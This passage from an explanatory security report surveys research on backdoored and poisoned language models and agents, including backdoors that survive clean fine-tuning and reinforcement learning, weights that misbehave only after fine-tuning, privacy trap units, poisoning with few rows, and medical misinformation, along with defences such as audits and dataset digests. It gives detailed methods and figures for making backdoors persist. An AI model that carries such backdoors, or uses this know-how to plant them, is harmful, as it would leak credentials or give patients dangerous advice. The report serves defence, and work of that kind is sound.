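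The fourth study, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), most closely resembles the work of a company that builds its own coding agent. The trigger was a comment in a source file, and the malicious response was a command that uploaded a file of credentials. The attacker knew the type of task and the software around the agent but had no access to the victim's data. The victim trained on records of successfully solved programming tasks, none of which the attacker had used.

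This training reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model, to 8% in one with 3 billion and to 7% in one with 30 billion. With PersistBD, which refines the backdoored model once more before release, the rates were 74%, 21% and 37% respectively. Even a low rate can matter, because an agent that uploads credentials 7% of the time it reads a file with the trigger will eventually upload them if it reads enough such files.

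### Why the results differ

Zhan and colleagues attribute survival to two properties of the released model. One is the strength of the backdoor, which they define as

S = −log(L_b + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The other is its compatibility with clean training:

C = (∇L_b · ∇L_c) / ‖∇L_b‖

This is the inner product from the earlier calculation, divided by the length of the backdoor gradient. Fine-tuning must weaken a strong backdoor more before the output changes, and it weakens a compatible one more slowly or not at all.

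To test the explanation, they made many variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, success after clean training ranged from 23% for the weakest to as much as 95% for the strongest. When strength stayed nearly constant, success generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. The variants didn't perfectly separate strength from compatibility, so the evidence supports a role for both but doesn't show how much each contributes.

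PersistBD trains a small adapter to raise both strength and compatibility, then merges it into the weights before release. In the 7-billion-parameter model, strength rose from 10.9 to 14.3, making the backdoor loss about 30 times lower. Compatibility rose from −0.079 to +0.016, so a typical clean update slightly reinforced the backdoor at the start, at least on the attacker's own clean data. The backdoor's success rate still dropped from 100% to 74%, because gradients change as training proceeds and the calculation holds only near the released weights.

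Both properties were necessary. Only 5% survived without the part of the objective that builds strength. When the part that builds compatibility was removed, the model also ran the malicious command on 99% of clean inputs, and the backdoor was gone within the first pass over the victim's data. That makes sense, because a backdoor that fires on clean inputs conflicts with the clean examples, so training corrects it directly.

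The same reasoning may explain MetaBackdoor's drop to 40%. Many news articles are longer than 64 tokens, so the victim's clean data probably contained the trigger many times, each time with a correct answer. Clean data would almost never contain a rare trigger phrase by accident. Wen and colleagues didn't test this explanation on the prompt-leaking model, but they did mix up to 100 clean examples of the trigger length into the poisoned data for a simpler backdoor. Success fell to 78% for a trigger of one exact length and held at 95% for a minimum-length trigger.

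The victim's choice of training data also matters. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary backdoor for another 3,100 updates on the same data, the backdoor's success rate dropped only from 20% to 17%. Switching to new data at that point brought it down to 2%. The newness of the data may not be the only reason, because the new records came from failed attempts at programming tasks and that run was longer than the one it was compared with.

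In an earlier version of the experiment, the attacker's and victim's data partly overlapped, and the ordinary backdoor kept 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one. The data that planted the backdoor shared only two complete records with the victim's data, so copied records can hardly explain the difference, though similar tasks in both sets might. A base model aimed at a popular public dataset is therefore a greater risk to a team that trains on that dataset than to a team with unusual data.

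Teams often mix some old training data into a new run so that the model keeps its earlier skills, and this also helped preserve the P-Trojan backdoor. Cui and colleagues mixed in old data for their two larger models. When they left the old sentiment data out for Qwen2.5-1.5B, attack success after the maths and code training was 67% instead of 100%, and sentiment accuracy fell from 88% to 81%. Because the trigger's gradient resembles that of the sentiment task, whatever preserves the task tends to preserve the backdoor. Freezing part of the weights also kept attack success at 100%.

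That last result should concern teams that use LoRA, although the studies mostly tested full fine-tuning and so don't show how often a backdoor in the base model survives adapter training. Even if an adapter suppresses the backdoor, removing the adapter restores it.

Some of the gap between studies comes from how they count successes. Zhan and colleagues allow the model one response to each triggered input and require the exact command. Boisvert and colleagues count a success if the agent performs the malicious action at any point in a task, which can take many steps. If an agent met the trigger ten times in a task and had an independent 20% chance of reacting each time, it would misbehave in 89% of tasks. Real steps aren't independent, and nobody has rescored one study by the other's rule, but backdoors with success rates of 20% and 90% may be more similar than they seem.

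The best evidence that the setting matters is Zhan and colleagues' test of P-Trojan, an attack from another study, on their coding agent, using the earlier data split. Its success after clean fine-tuning was 52%, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor and 80% for PersistBD. An attack that survived almost intact in small models that label film reviews thus lost nearly half its success in a larger model that writes code. Combining P-Trojan's optimised trigger with PersistBD raised success to 100%.

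Cui and colleagues' result for BadEdit, which changes weights directly instead of training on poisoned data, fits the strength explanation less well. Its success rate was only 49–69% at release, but it was still 51–55% after both rounds of clean training. This could be a weak backdoor that lasts, or the 51–55% may include little real attack success. If the attacker's target was one of the two sentiment labels, a clean model would also give that label to about half of a balanced test set.

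### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Developers of agents often add a round of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Zhan and colleagues ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning after the supervised fine-tuning. The score depended on whether the agent had fixed a software fault, with partial credit for a repair that resembled the known solution.

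The ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model stayed at 20%, and the PersistBD version rose from 74% to 76%. The other models changed by one percentage point. When the trigger appeared at the first possible place in the task, the ordinary backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12%, and PersistBD in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 34% to 42%.

These increases are weak evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens backdoors. Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, so chance could produce differences of six or eight percentage points. The rise from 51% to 70% in the experiment with overlapping data is harder to explain by chance, but other tests showed no change or a small decline. Zhan and colleagues do not establish what caused the increases or whether they would happen again.

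The finding that reinforcement learning fails to remove a backdoor has stronger support, because a second team found the same result on a different task. Boisvert and colleagues started with an agent trained on data that was 5% poisoned, then ran three passes of reinforcement learning over 200 clean retail tasks. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

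There are two likely reasons. First, the trigger never came up during training, so the agent was never penalised for the malicious action. Even if it had come up, an agent that leaked data and then completed its task would still have received full marks from a program that checks only the outcome. Second, the updates were much smaller, because Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 for reinforcement learning, a hundredth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning. Training therefore had less opportunity to remove the backdoor from the weights.

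### Weights that misbehave only after fine-tuning

A conventional backdoor already works in the downloaded model, so a tester who happened to try the trigger could expose it. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes base models that behave well until someone fine-tunes them. The fine-tuning itself is the trigger, and afterwards the model can misbehave in response to ordinary requests that contain no special word.

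The objective again has two levels, with an additional demand on the released model:

minimise L_normal(θ) + λ L_bad(FT(θ))

L_normal is low when the released weights θ perform well and show no sign of the unwanted behaviour, and L_bad is low when the same weights show that behaviour after fine-tuning. Kurita's team approximated the victim's training by the direction of its first step, whereas this attack simulates several steps of it.

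The simulation uses techniques from meta-learning, the search for starting weights from which later training will go a certain way. The attacker makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on ordinary data, as a victim would. The attacker then measures how strongly the copy shows the unwanted behaviour and changes the original weights so that the next copy will show it more strongly. Each round also adjusts the original to keep it well behaved. After many rounds, the released weights are close to weights that produce the bad behaviour, and common kinds of fine-tuning move them there.

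The attacker doesn't know the victim's dataset, so the attack works only if different datasets push the weights in similar directions. Gloaguen and colleagues found enough similarity for it to succeed with several models. The unwanted behaviour still appeared when the dataset, number of steps, learning-rate schedule and training method varied. They demonstrated the attack with unsolicited advertising, refusals of harmless requests and weaker resistance to jailbreaks.

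Weakened resistance to jailbreaks would be the hardest of the three to recognise as an attack. Benign fine-tuning can also weaken an untampered model's safety training, so a hospital that noticed the problem would probably blame its own data or settings. Advertising in a clinical summary would be obvious at once. In either case, testing the base model before fine-tuning gives no assurance about the fine-tuned model.

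More clean training tends to reduce the risk from an ordinary backdoor, or at least does not increase it. When the hidden behaviour is switched on by fine-tuning, the victim's own training completes the attack, so a team that used the downloaded model unchanged would be safer than one that adapted it with care.

### Base weights that record the victim's data

*Privacy Backdoors: Stealing Data with Corrupted Pretrained Models* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows that an attacker can prepare base weights so that fine-tuning writes individual training examples into them. An attacker may want this data more than control over the model's answers. For a hospital, losing the data could be worse, since patients can sometimes be recognised from clinical notes even after their names are removed.

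The attack makes use of the way a single unit in a network learns. Take a unit with weights w and an offset b that receives an input x, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text inside the model. Its output is

h = max(0, w · x + b)

If w · x + b is negative, the unit is off and learns nothing from that example. If it is positive and the loss changes with h at a rate g, the gradient is g·x for the weights and g for the offset. One plain training step with learning rate η then changes them by

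Δw = −η g x and Δb = −η g

Dividing the change in each weight by the change in the offset gives x, the unit's input, exactly. Someone who has the weights and offset from before and after the step can therefore recover that input. For example, if the input was 0.3, −1.2 and 0.8, with η = 0.01 and g = 5, the weights change by −0.015, 0.06 and −0.04 and the offset by −0.05. Dividing each weight change by −0.05 returns the original three numbers.

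In an untampered model, thousands of examples activate the same unit, and their updates mix together in its weights. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed trap units that each respond to very few inputs. The update that records an example in a trap also switches the trap off, so later examples can't overwrite it. An attacker who places many traps in the base model can collect many examples.

The attacker has to see the fine-tuned weights to read the traps directly. Publishing a model on a hub gives the attacker that access, but the hospital in this example keeps its model on its own server. LoRA also blocks this trap, because the unit is frozen and its weights don't change during fine-tuning. The exact division applies to plain gradient steps. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, which makes recovery less direct.

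Differential privacy is another protection. It adds enough noise during training to put a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single example. Teams often choose a loose limit because they assume real attacks fall far short of it, but Feng and Tramèr found that a tampered base model lets an attacker come close to the limit. A privacy setting that is adequate for an untampered base model may therefore be too weak for one from an unknown publisher.

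A less ambitious attacker tries only to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. That alone can be sensitive, for instance when the data came from a clinic for a single disease and so reveals a patient's diagnosis. In a separate 2024 paper on privacy backdoors, Yuxin Wen and colleagues showed that poisoning the base weights makes such guesses considerably more reliable after the victim has fine-tuned the model.

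### What a tampered checkpoint costs

An attacker needs little computing power because they start from an open model that someone else has already trained. Cui and colleagues used a single machine with five RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards, and each stage of fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour. That figure excludes the search for a trigger, and their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models need more memory, which an attacker can rent by the hour.

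PersistBD adds little compute. Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor with 1,000 updates of eight examples each, then refined it with 500 updates of two examples each. The attacker's final run therefore used 9,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 24,000 in the victim's clean fine-tuning, which the backdoor had to withstand. The experiments needed to find good settings would require additional compute.

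Attackers don't need much data either. BadEdit used 15 prompts, and Wen and colleagues used 90 poisoned samples to plant a length-triggered backdoor with an average success rate of 91%. *Watch your steps* repeatedly simulates the victim's fine-tuning, which takes more computation than ordinary poisoning, but the attacker has to run this process only once for each released model.

Preserving the model's normal abilities is harder. Zhan and colleagues' backdoor cut the share of software tasks that the 30-billion-parameter coding model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, so few developers would choose it over the original. At release, the 7-billion-parameter PersistBD model also ran the malicious command on about 5% of inputs without the trigger, which a careful tester could notice. P-Trojan did less damage at release, but some damage showed later. After all the clean training, its version of Qwen2.5-1.5B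 solved 41% of maths problems, compared with 59% for an untampered model given the same training.

Such losses seem avoidable. The smaller P-Trojan models did about as well on maths as their untampered counterparts, and most of the length-triggered models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. An attacker can also discard failed versions and publish only the best one, whereas a research paper reports the average or a fixed setting. The published losses are therefore better evidence of what these methods do on a first attempt than of what a patient attacker could achieve.

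## Poisoned domain datasets

The hospital's training set includes a public collection of medical questions and answers. Even if the base checkpoint is clean, anyone who wrote or edited part of that collection can influence the finished model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) lists both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

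Some poisoned rows plant a backdoor by pairing a trigger with the attacker's answer. Some have no trigger but contain a false statement, such as a wrong dose. Others contain nothing a reader would object to. The attacker's method determines how many rows are needed and whether a reviewer could find them.

### Backdoors from a few dozen rows

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned rows it takes to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that normally refuses harmful requests. Each poisoned row contained a harmful question, the backdoor's trigger and a harmful answer. For each of these, they added a row with a harmful question, no trigger and a refusal. The refusals teach the model to限 its harmful answers to prompts with the trigger, so it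 still passes a safety test that doesn't contain the trigger. The rest of the data was ordinary instructions.

Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 rows made little difference to attack success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned rows. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo when it was trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In one test, the trigger made that model answer English questions in German. The attack's success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned rows, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. Ninety rows are 0.09% of the largest dataset.

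For this test, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR), with n rows in total and β poisoned ones:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving it for the number of poisoned rows gives

β = [ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/ASR)] / ln(1/0.9)

The formula depends on dataset size only through the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 rows to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned rows needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The shape of the curve is more reliable than its constants. With the printed constants, the formula predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned rows, well below the 50 to 90 in the experiments, perhaps because the constants were rounded. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas could fit the data equally well.

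Clean rows probably dilute the poison so little because they lack the trigger and so barely affect the model's response to it, which is also why clean fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place. Each poisoned row trains the model directly towards the attacker's answer.

The number of poisoned rows needed does depend on how the victim trains. With 1,000 rows in total, the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo needed about 20 poisoned rows at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth of the highest. In the Llama tests, the attack worked best when the poisoned rows were scattered through the dataset. When they all came first, a long stretch of clean training afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Most training scripts shuffle the data, so an attacker usually gets the most favourable order without arranging it.

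Training that contradicts the backdoor weakens it much faster than clean training on other subjects. Souly and colleagues further trained the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, and 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. The hospital could do the same only if it knew or guessed what behaviour the attacker had planted.

A general benchmark wouldn't have given the hospital a reason to check for a backdoor. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 rows of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it. On an easy science test it scored 75%, compared with 50% for a model fine-tuned on the same amount of unpoisoned data, so an engineer choosing between them by score would have picked the one with the backdoor. Both scored below the original model's 95%, partly because they had become less likely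 to answer with a single letter. The test had only 100 questions, so the exact gap between the two is uncertain.

### The same question in pretraining

The best-known number from this study, 250 documents, concerns pretraining, the much larger first stage in which a model is trained on general text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were also trained on more text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the standard runs. The poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by random tokens, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

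The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

This result concerns the publisher's data behind the hospital's base checkpoint, not the question set that the hospital adds. Souly and colleagues didn't show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they planted the language-switching backdoor in a partly pretrained model and then trained the model to answer in English, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero.

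### Answers that contain nothing harmful

A dataset supplier might scan the answers for dangerous content and catch the rows that Souly and colleagues used. But Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, planted a backdoor without any harmful answers. Their study covers only fine-tuning. Each poisoned row had an unsafe question followed by an arbitrary extra word, with just "Sure" as the answer. As in Souly and colleagues' study, an equal number of unsafe questions without the extra word were paired with refusals.

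The poisoned rows train the model to agree when the trigger appears. Any harmful content that follows comes from knowledge already in the base model. In Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, about 50 poisoned rows were enough to make the model agree nearly every time. It then gave a harmful answer in 60–80% of cases. The threshold was about the same for datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 rows. Without the trigger, the 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time.

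GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure", but it stopped after that word. Tan and colleagues think its stronger safety training separates agreeing from answering. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so the fine-tuning method could also be part of the reason.

A human reader might still have noticed these rows despite their harmless answers, because the questions were unsafe and a bare "Sure" is an odd reply to them. To see how general the effect was, Tan and colleagues also tested training data with only harmless questions, and the attack became much weaker. The small Llama model gave harmful answers to about 20% of unsafe questions with the trigger and 5% without it, and it needed roughly 150 poisoned rows to agree consistently. The evidence that entirely innocent-looking rows can create a strong backdoor is therefore weaker than it appears from the 80% figure.

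The pattern is easy to find by sorting the dataset by answer, which takes seconds and groups the identical one-word replies. Tan and colleagues recommend this kind of structural check, as well as a search for words that recur at the start or end of questions. An attacker who knew of these checks could vary the replies and the triggers.

### A demonstration with ten rows

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open model with even fewer examples, according to Digital Trends, which cites The Register. She first fine-tuned the model to break a coding convention it had been told to follow. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it reliably write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work cost less than $100 and took about an hour. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

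Ten poisoned examples is plausible given the other counts. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 20 at a high learning rate, and a script that goes through the dataset several times would show the model each example more than once. But the report doesn't give the model, the number of clean rows or the success rate. If the ten examples made up most of the training set, the result shows how easily an attacker can fine-tune and publish a bad model, but it is weaker evidence that ten rows hidden among 10,000 in someone else's dataset would work.

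Semgrep, the security company where Paxton-Fear works, states in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. It also points out that nobody can reliably detect such poisoning. The lack of known cases is therefore only mildly reassuring.

### False advice without a trigger

An attacker who wants a clinical model to recommend the wrong drug to everyone does not need a trigger. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning on summaries of 1,000 real hospital discharge notes. The harmful answers contained advice against COVID-19 vaccination, to combine ibuprofen unsafely with the blood thinner warfarin, or to order unnecessary scans.

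The models learned all three. On 200 further notes, GPT-4o recommended the vaccine in 99.5% of cases after training on clean answers and in 20.4% after training on poisoned ones. For the open model Llama-3.3 70B, the rate of recommending the dangerous drug combination rose from 5% to 95%. The models also learned to give convincing reasons, such as that a patient's existing illness made the vaccine risky.

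These attacks needed far more than a few dozen rows. Harmful advice became steadily more common as Yang and colleagues raised the proportion of poisoned rows. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about three quarters of the rows were poisoned, and for vaccination it was still growing after that.

A short calculation shows why a false fact without a trigger might behave so differently from a backdoor. Suppose a proportion p of the training answers to a certain kind of question are the attacker's and the rest are correct. If the model gives the attacker's answer with probability q, its average loss on these questions is

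L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = p. If 5% of the answers to a question are false, the model that best fits the data gives the false answer 5% of the time. Clean rows lower p here because they contain answers to the same question. With a trigger, p is 100% among the inputs that contain it, however many clean rows are in the rest of the dataset.

The relevant proportion is that of poisoned rows among all rows on the same subject. For a rare subject, an attacker can make this proportion large with very little text. Suppose the hospital's question set has 10,000 rows, of which only eight concern a particular anticoagulant. If an attacker falsifies six of them, three quarters of the training rows about that drug are false. This calculation ignores the base model's earlier training, which may make a strong model less susceptible to the false rows.

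This may also explain a result from pretraining. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text. NYU Langone, whose researchers took part, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The study's supplement shows that terms such as depression and stroke are common in The Pile, while the names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical terms. Misinformation that makes up a tiny fraction of the whole dataset could therefore be a sizeable fraction of the text about one medicine.

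The hospital can't transfer that percentage to its own dataset. If 10,000 rows contain 500 tokens each, 0.001% of the total is 50 tokens, a tenth of one row. The results so far use different units and come from different stages of training:

| Study | Stage | Amount of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 documents in billions of tokens | Gibberish after the trigger |
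| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 50–90 rows in 1,000–100,000 | Over 80% success on GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Tan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | About 50 rows in 1,000–10,000 | 60–80% harmful answers on Llama |
| Paxton-Fear, in Digital Trends | Fine-tuning | 10 examples, total unknown | Vulnerable code, no rate given |
| *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* | Pretraining | 0.001% of the training data | Greater risk of medical harm |
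| Yang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Large proportions of 1,000 notes | Harmful advice as the usual answer |

General medical exams are a poor way to find such changes. Yang and colleagues used three standard question sets to compare GPT-4o models trained on clean answers with models trained on poisoned ones, and most scores differed by less than four percentage points. The largest gap was for the drug task in one set, where the clean model scored 67.7% and the poisoned model 61.2%. That gap is too big to dismiss as chance, but an engineer without the clean model would have no reason to find 61.2% suspicious. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to separate clean from malicious answers, its accuracy was below 1%, which probably means it accepted nearly every malicious one.

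A more promising check compares medical statements with a database of known facts. The *Nature Medicine* study checked a model's output against a knowledge graph, which stores relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The hospital could screen the answers in a dataset the same way before training, but it would still have to trust the source of the graph.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

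Training data increasingly comes from other models, and such data can carry traits that do not appear in the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers, which contained no mention of cats. A second model, the student, trained on these sequences and sometimes took on the obsession, enthusiastically naming the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

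Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers found it in Gemma-3-4B. The teacher and student have to share the same base model, a condition that matters for supply chains. When Cloud and colleagues paired a teacher with a student from a different base, the trait generally didn't pass to the student.

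The reason becomes clearer if the teacher differs from the shared base θ₀ by a small change in its weights, δ. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to reproduce the teacher's output on some set of texts. Let J be the matrix that describes how much each output changes when each weight changes. The gap between the two models' outputs is then roughly Jδ, and one training step to reduce the squared gap moves the student's weights by

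Δ = η JᵀJδ

To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of the two changes:

δ · Δ = η ‖Jδ‖²

Because a squared length is never negative, copying the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst leaves it no further away in that direction, whatever the texts are about. If part of δ encodes a preference for cats, the student can acquire some of that preference from numbers the teacher generates. If the student starts from a different base, the matrices differ and the product can be positive or negative.

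This argument covers a single small training step and a teacher whose weights have been altered. The cat-loving teacher was given only an instruction, which changes a model's output but not its weights, so the argument explains that experiment by analogy.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is, attributing it to the low-rank adapters (LoRA) that many fine-tuning jobs use. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method. If the claim is right, a team that trains all the weights is at less risk. That would help the hospital little, since a small team is most likely to choose LoRA.

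An attacker could take a popular open base model, give it an unwanted trait and use it to generate a medical question set. Anyone who fine-tuned the same base on that set would be exposed to the trait, and popular bases have tens of thousands of derivatives. The published demonstrations involve simple traits such as a favourite animal, so they do not establish whether a precise clinical bias would pass the same way. Filters and human readers cannot solve the problem by removing suspicious rows, because no row is suspicious. Knowing which model generated the data would help, because a hospital could then choose a different base for its own model or avoid the dataset.

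### An audit by random sample

Many teams check a dataset by reading some of it. Suppose the hospital's public question set has 10,000 rows, an attacker has poisoned 10 of them, and a clinician reads 300 chosen at random. The first poisoned row has a 9,700 in 10,000 chance of lying outside the sample. Given that it does, the second has a chance of 9,699 in 9,999, and so on. The probability of missing all ten is

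(9,700/10,000) × (9,699/9,999) × … × (9,691/9,991) ≈ 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

The clinician has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one poisoned row after reading 300 rows, which takes five hours at a minute per row. Raising that chance to 95% would mean reading about 2,600 rows, which is more than a week's full-time work.

| Poisoned rows | Rows in total | Chance that 300 random rows include one | Rows to read for a 95% chance |
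|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 97% | 260 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 78% | 580 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 14% | 5,800 |

Because the count is nearly constant, the attack in the last two rows of the table works about as well in the larger dataset, but the reviewer has to read ten times as much to find it. Collecting more data from the same untrusted sources doesn't make a team safer and makes its audit less effective.

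These figures assume that the reader recognises every poisoned row they see. If the reader recognises only half of them, the 26% falls to 14%. The reader will probably recognise an unsafe question with a harmful answer, while spotting a plausible but wrong dose may take a specialist. No reader could recognise the numbers from a cat-loving teacher model as poisoned, even after reading all 10,000 rows.

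Random reading is also inefficient for finding some attacks. Sorting by answer would expose a block of identical replies. In the anticoagulant example, the hospital could search for the drug's name and check all eight rows in ten minutes, whereas a random sample of 300 would have only about a 17% chance of including any of the six false ones. A good audit therefore combines a random sample with structural checks and a full reading of the rows on subjects where an error would do the most harm. Finding a single bad row is often enough, because the reviewer can then search the rest for similar ones.

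### Datasets that change after review

Auditing a dataset does little good if the training job later reads different data. This risk is most obvious in datasets that consist of links. Large collections of captioned images, for example, often contain only the captions and the images' web addresses, so each user downloads the images separately.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed how an attacker could poison a dataset distributed as a list of links. Some of the linked websites no longer exist, and anyone can buy their expired domain names and control what later users download from the old addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning because the dataset's compiler and its later users see different content at the same link. The researchers found that an attacker could gain control of a modest fraction of several popular datasets, in some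 cases through domains that had expired months earlier. They also checked for existing abuse and reported that nobody was exploiting the weakness at the time.

The same researchers considered websites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Dataset builders usually work from periodic copies of the site, so an attacker who makes a false edit just before a copy is made gets it into the dataset, even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. Souly and colleagues cite the researchers' estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset.

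These experiments are from 2023 and concern web-scale pretraining data. A fine-tuning dataset usually contains its text directly, so expired domains matter less. But datasets on Hugging Face are kept in version-controlled repositories, like models, and a script that requests one by name gets the current version. Some scripts read rows from the hub during training and never save a complete local copy, so there is nothing to compare afterwards. Chen and colleagues found that 8% of models changed substantively after release. That figure doesn't cover datasets, but it shows that such changes are ordinary on the hub, and most are presumably corrections.

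### What a dataset digest would catch

The hospital can close this gap by computing a digest of every file when the clinician reviews the dataset. Just before training, the job computes the digests again and stops if any differ.

| What happened | Does the digest from the review reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone changed rows in the hospital's storage after review | Yes |
| The publisher changed the dataset on the hub after review | Yes, even if the change was innocent |
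| A linked image or page changed, but the list of links did not | Only if the digest covers the downloaded content |
| The supplier included poisoned rows from the start | No |
| A false edit entered a copy of a website before the review | No |
| A model with a hidden trait generated the rows | No |

If the engineer computes the first digest on the day of training, it shows only that the data stayed the same from then on. A script that cleans or reformats the reviewed dataset writes new files, which the original digest doesn't cover, so they need digests of their own. For data behind links, strict checking also rejects harmless changes, such as a website compressing an image differently.

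A supplier's signature would not change any "no" in the table to a "yes", because the supplier may have unknowingly signed poisoned rows. A digest also does not determine how often training uses each row, which depends on the number of epochs and the sampling weights.

A dataset's digest has some value even when the data is poisoned. If researchers later discover poison in one version of a public dataset, the hospital can use the digest to check which of its models, if any, were trained on that exact version. If it had recorded only the dataset's name, it would have to suspect every model trained on any version.

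## Hyperparameters, data order and training code as ways in

Even if the hospital's base checkpoint and dataset are authentic, anyone who can edit the training recipe can still alter the finished model. Changing settings such as the learning rate can strengthen or weaken what is already in the data and base weights, but it can't specify a new behaviour. Control over the order of the examples gives an attacker somewhat more influence over the model, and control over the training code gives almost complete influence.

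### The influence of one example

Each training step averages the gradients of the b examples in a batch. If a poisoned example z is in the batch, its own share of the update is

−(η/b) ∇ℓ(θₜ; z)

where ℓ is the loss on that one example. The example contributes another share every time it appears. Suppose the script makes E passes over the dataset and draws z on average m times per pass, where m is its sampling weight and normally equals 1. If the example's gradient stayed close to some vector g throughout, its total contribution to the weights would be about

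Δθ ≈ −(η E m / b) g

An attacker can increase the contribution of poisoned rows to the weights by raising the learning rate, the number of epochs or the sampling weight of their source, or by using smaller batches. For example, doubling the learning rate, raising the number of epochs from three to six and giving the source a sampling weight of 5 multiplies the contribution by 20, though none of these values would look strange in a configuration file. Ten poisoned rows then change the weights about as much as 200 would have under the original settings.

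The formula overstates the effect of long training, because the gradient shrinks as the model learns the example. The gradient at the model's output is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability of the attacker's answer, so it is small once q reaches 99%. Souly and colleagues found a similar shortfall in GPT-3.5-turbo, where a learning rate 16 times as high reduced the number of poisoned rows needed by a factor of only 4.5.

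Raising the learning rate or the number of epochs increases the influence of clean rows as well as poisoned ones. This hardly protects the hospital against a backdoor, since clean rows barely affect the model's response to the trigger. When the attacker wants the model to learn a false statement without a trigger, correct rows on the same subject counteract the false ones, so the attacker gains mainly from raising the sampling weight of the false rows. For example, if two of the eight rows about an anticoagulant are false and those two have a sampling weight of 5, the model trains on ten false answers for every six correct ones.

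### Amplifying poison that is already there

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests this arithmetic most directly, using a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a program that trains and runs models and accepts outside packages. Such an extension can read and change the gradients after the program computes them and before the optimiser uses them, without altering the training script or the dataset.

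A partner of the attacker adds one poisoned image to the training data. It carries a backdoor trigger and a faint noise pattern that only the extension recognises. When the extension detects the pattern, it removes it, so that the model learns the trigger instead. It then replays the image in the next k batches and multiplies the gradient by s. The effective share of poison in the training data becomes

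p_eff = p₀ · k · s

where p₀ is the original share. With k = 200 and s = 5, the image counts a thousandfold. Rahaman and colleagues kept s at 5 because a larger value could push the poisoned gradient above the largest clean one in the batch, which a monitoring tool might notice. Repetition supplies the rest.

Tests of the method used image classifiers, three standard datasets and two kinds of trigger. With a single poisoned image, the backdoor worked on 0.1–3.2% of triggered inputs without the extension and 92–98% with it. Without the extension, one of the triggers worked on only 63–69% of inputs even when 10% of the images were poisoned.

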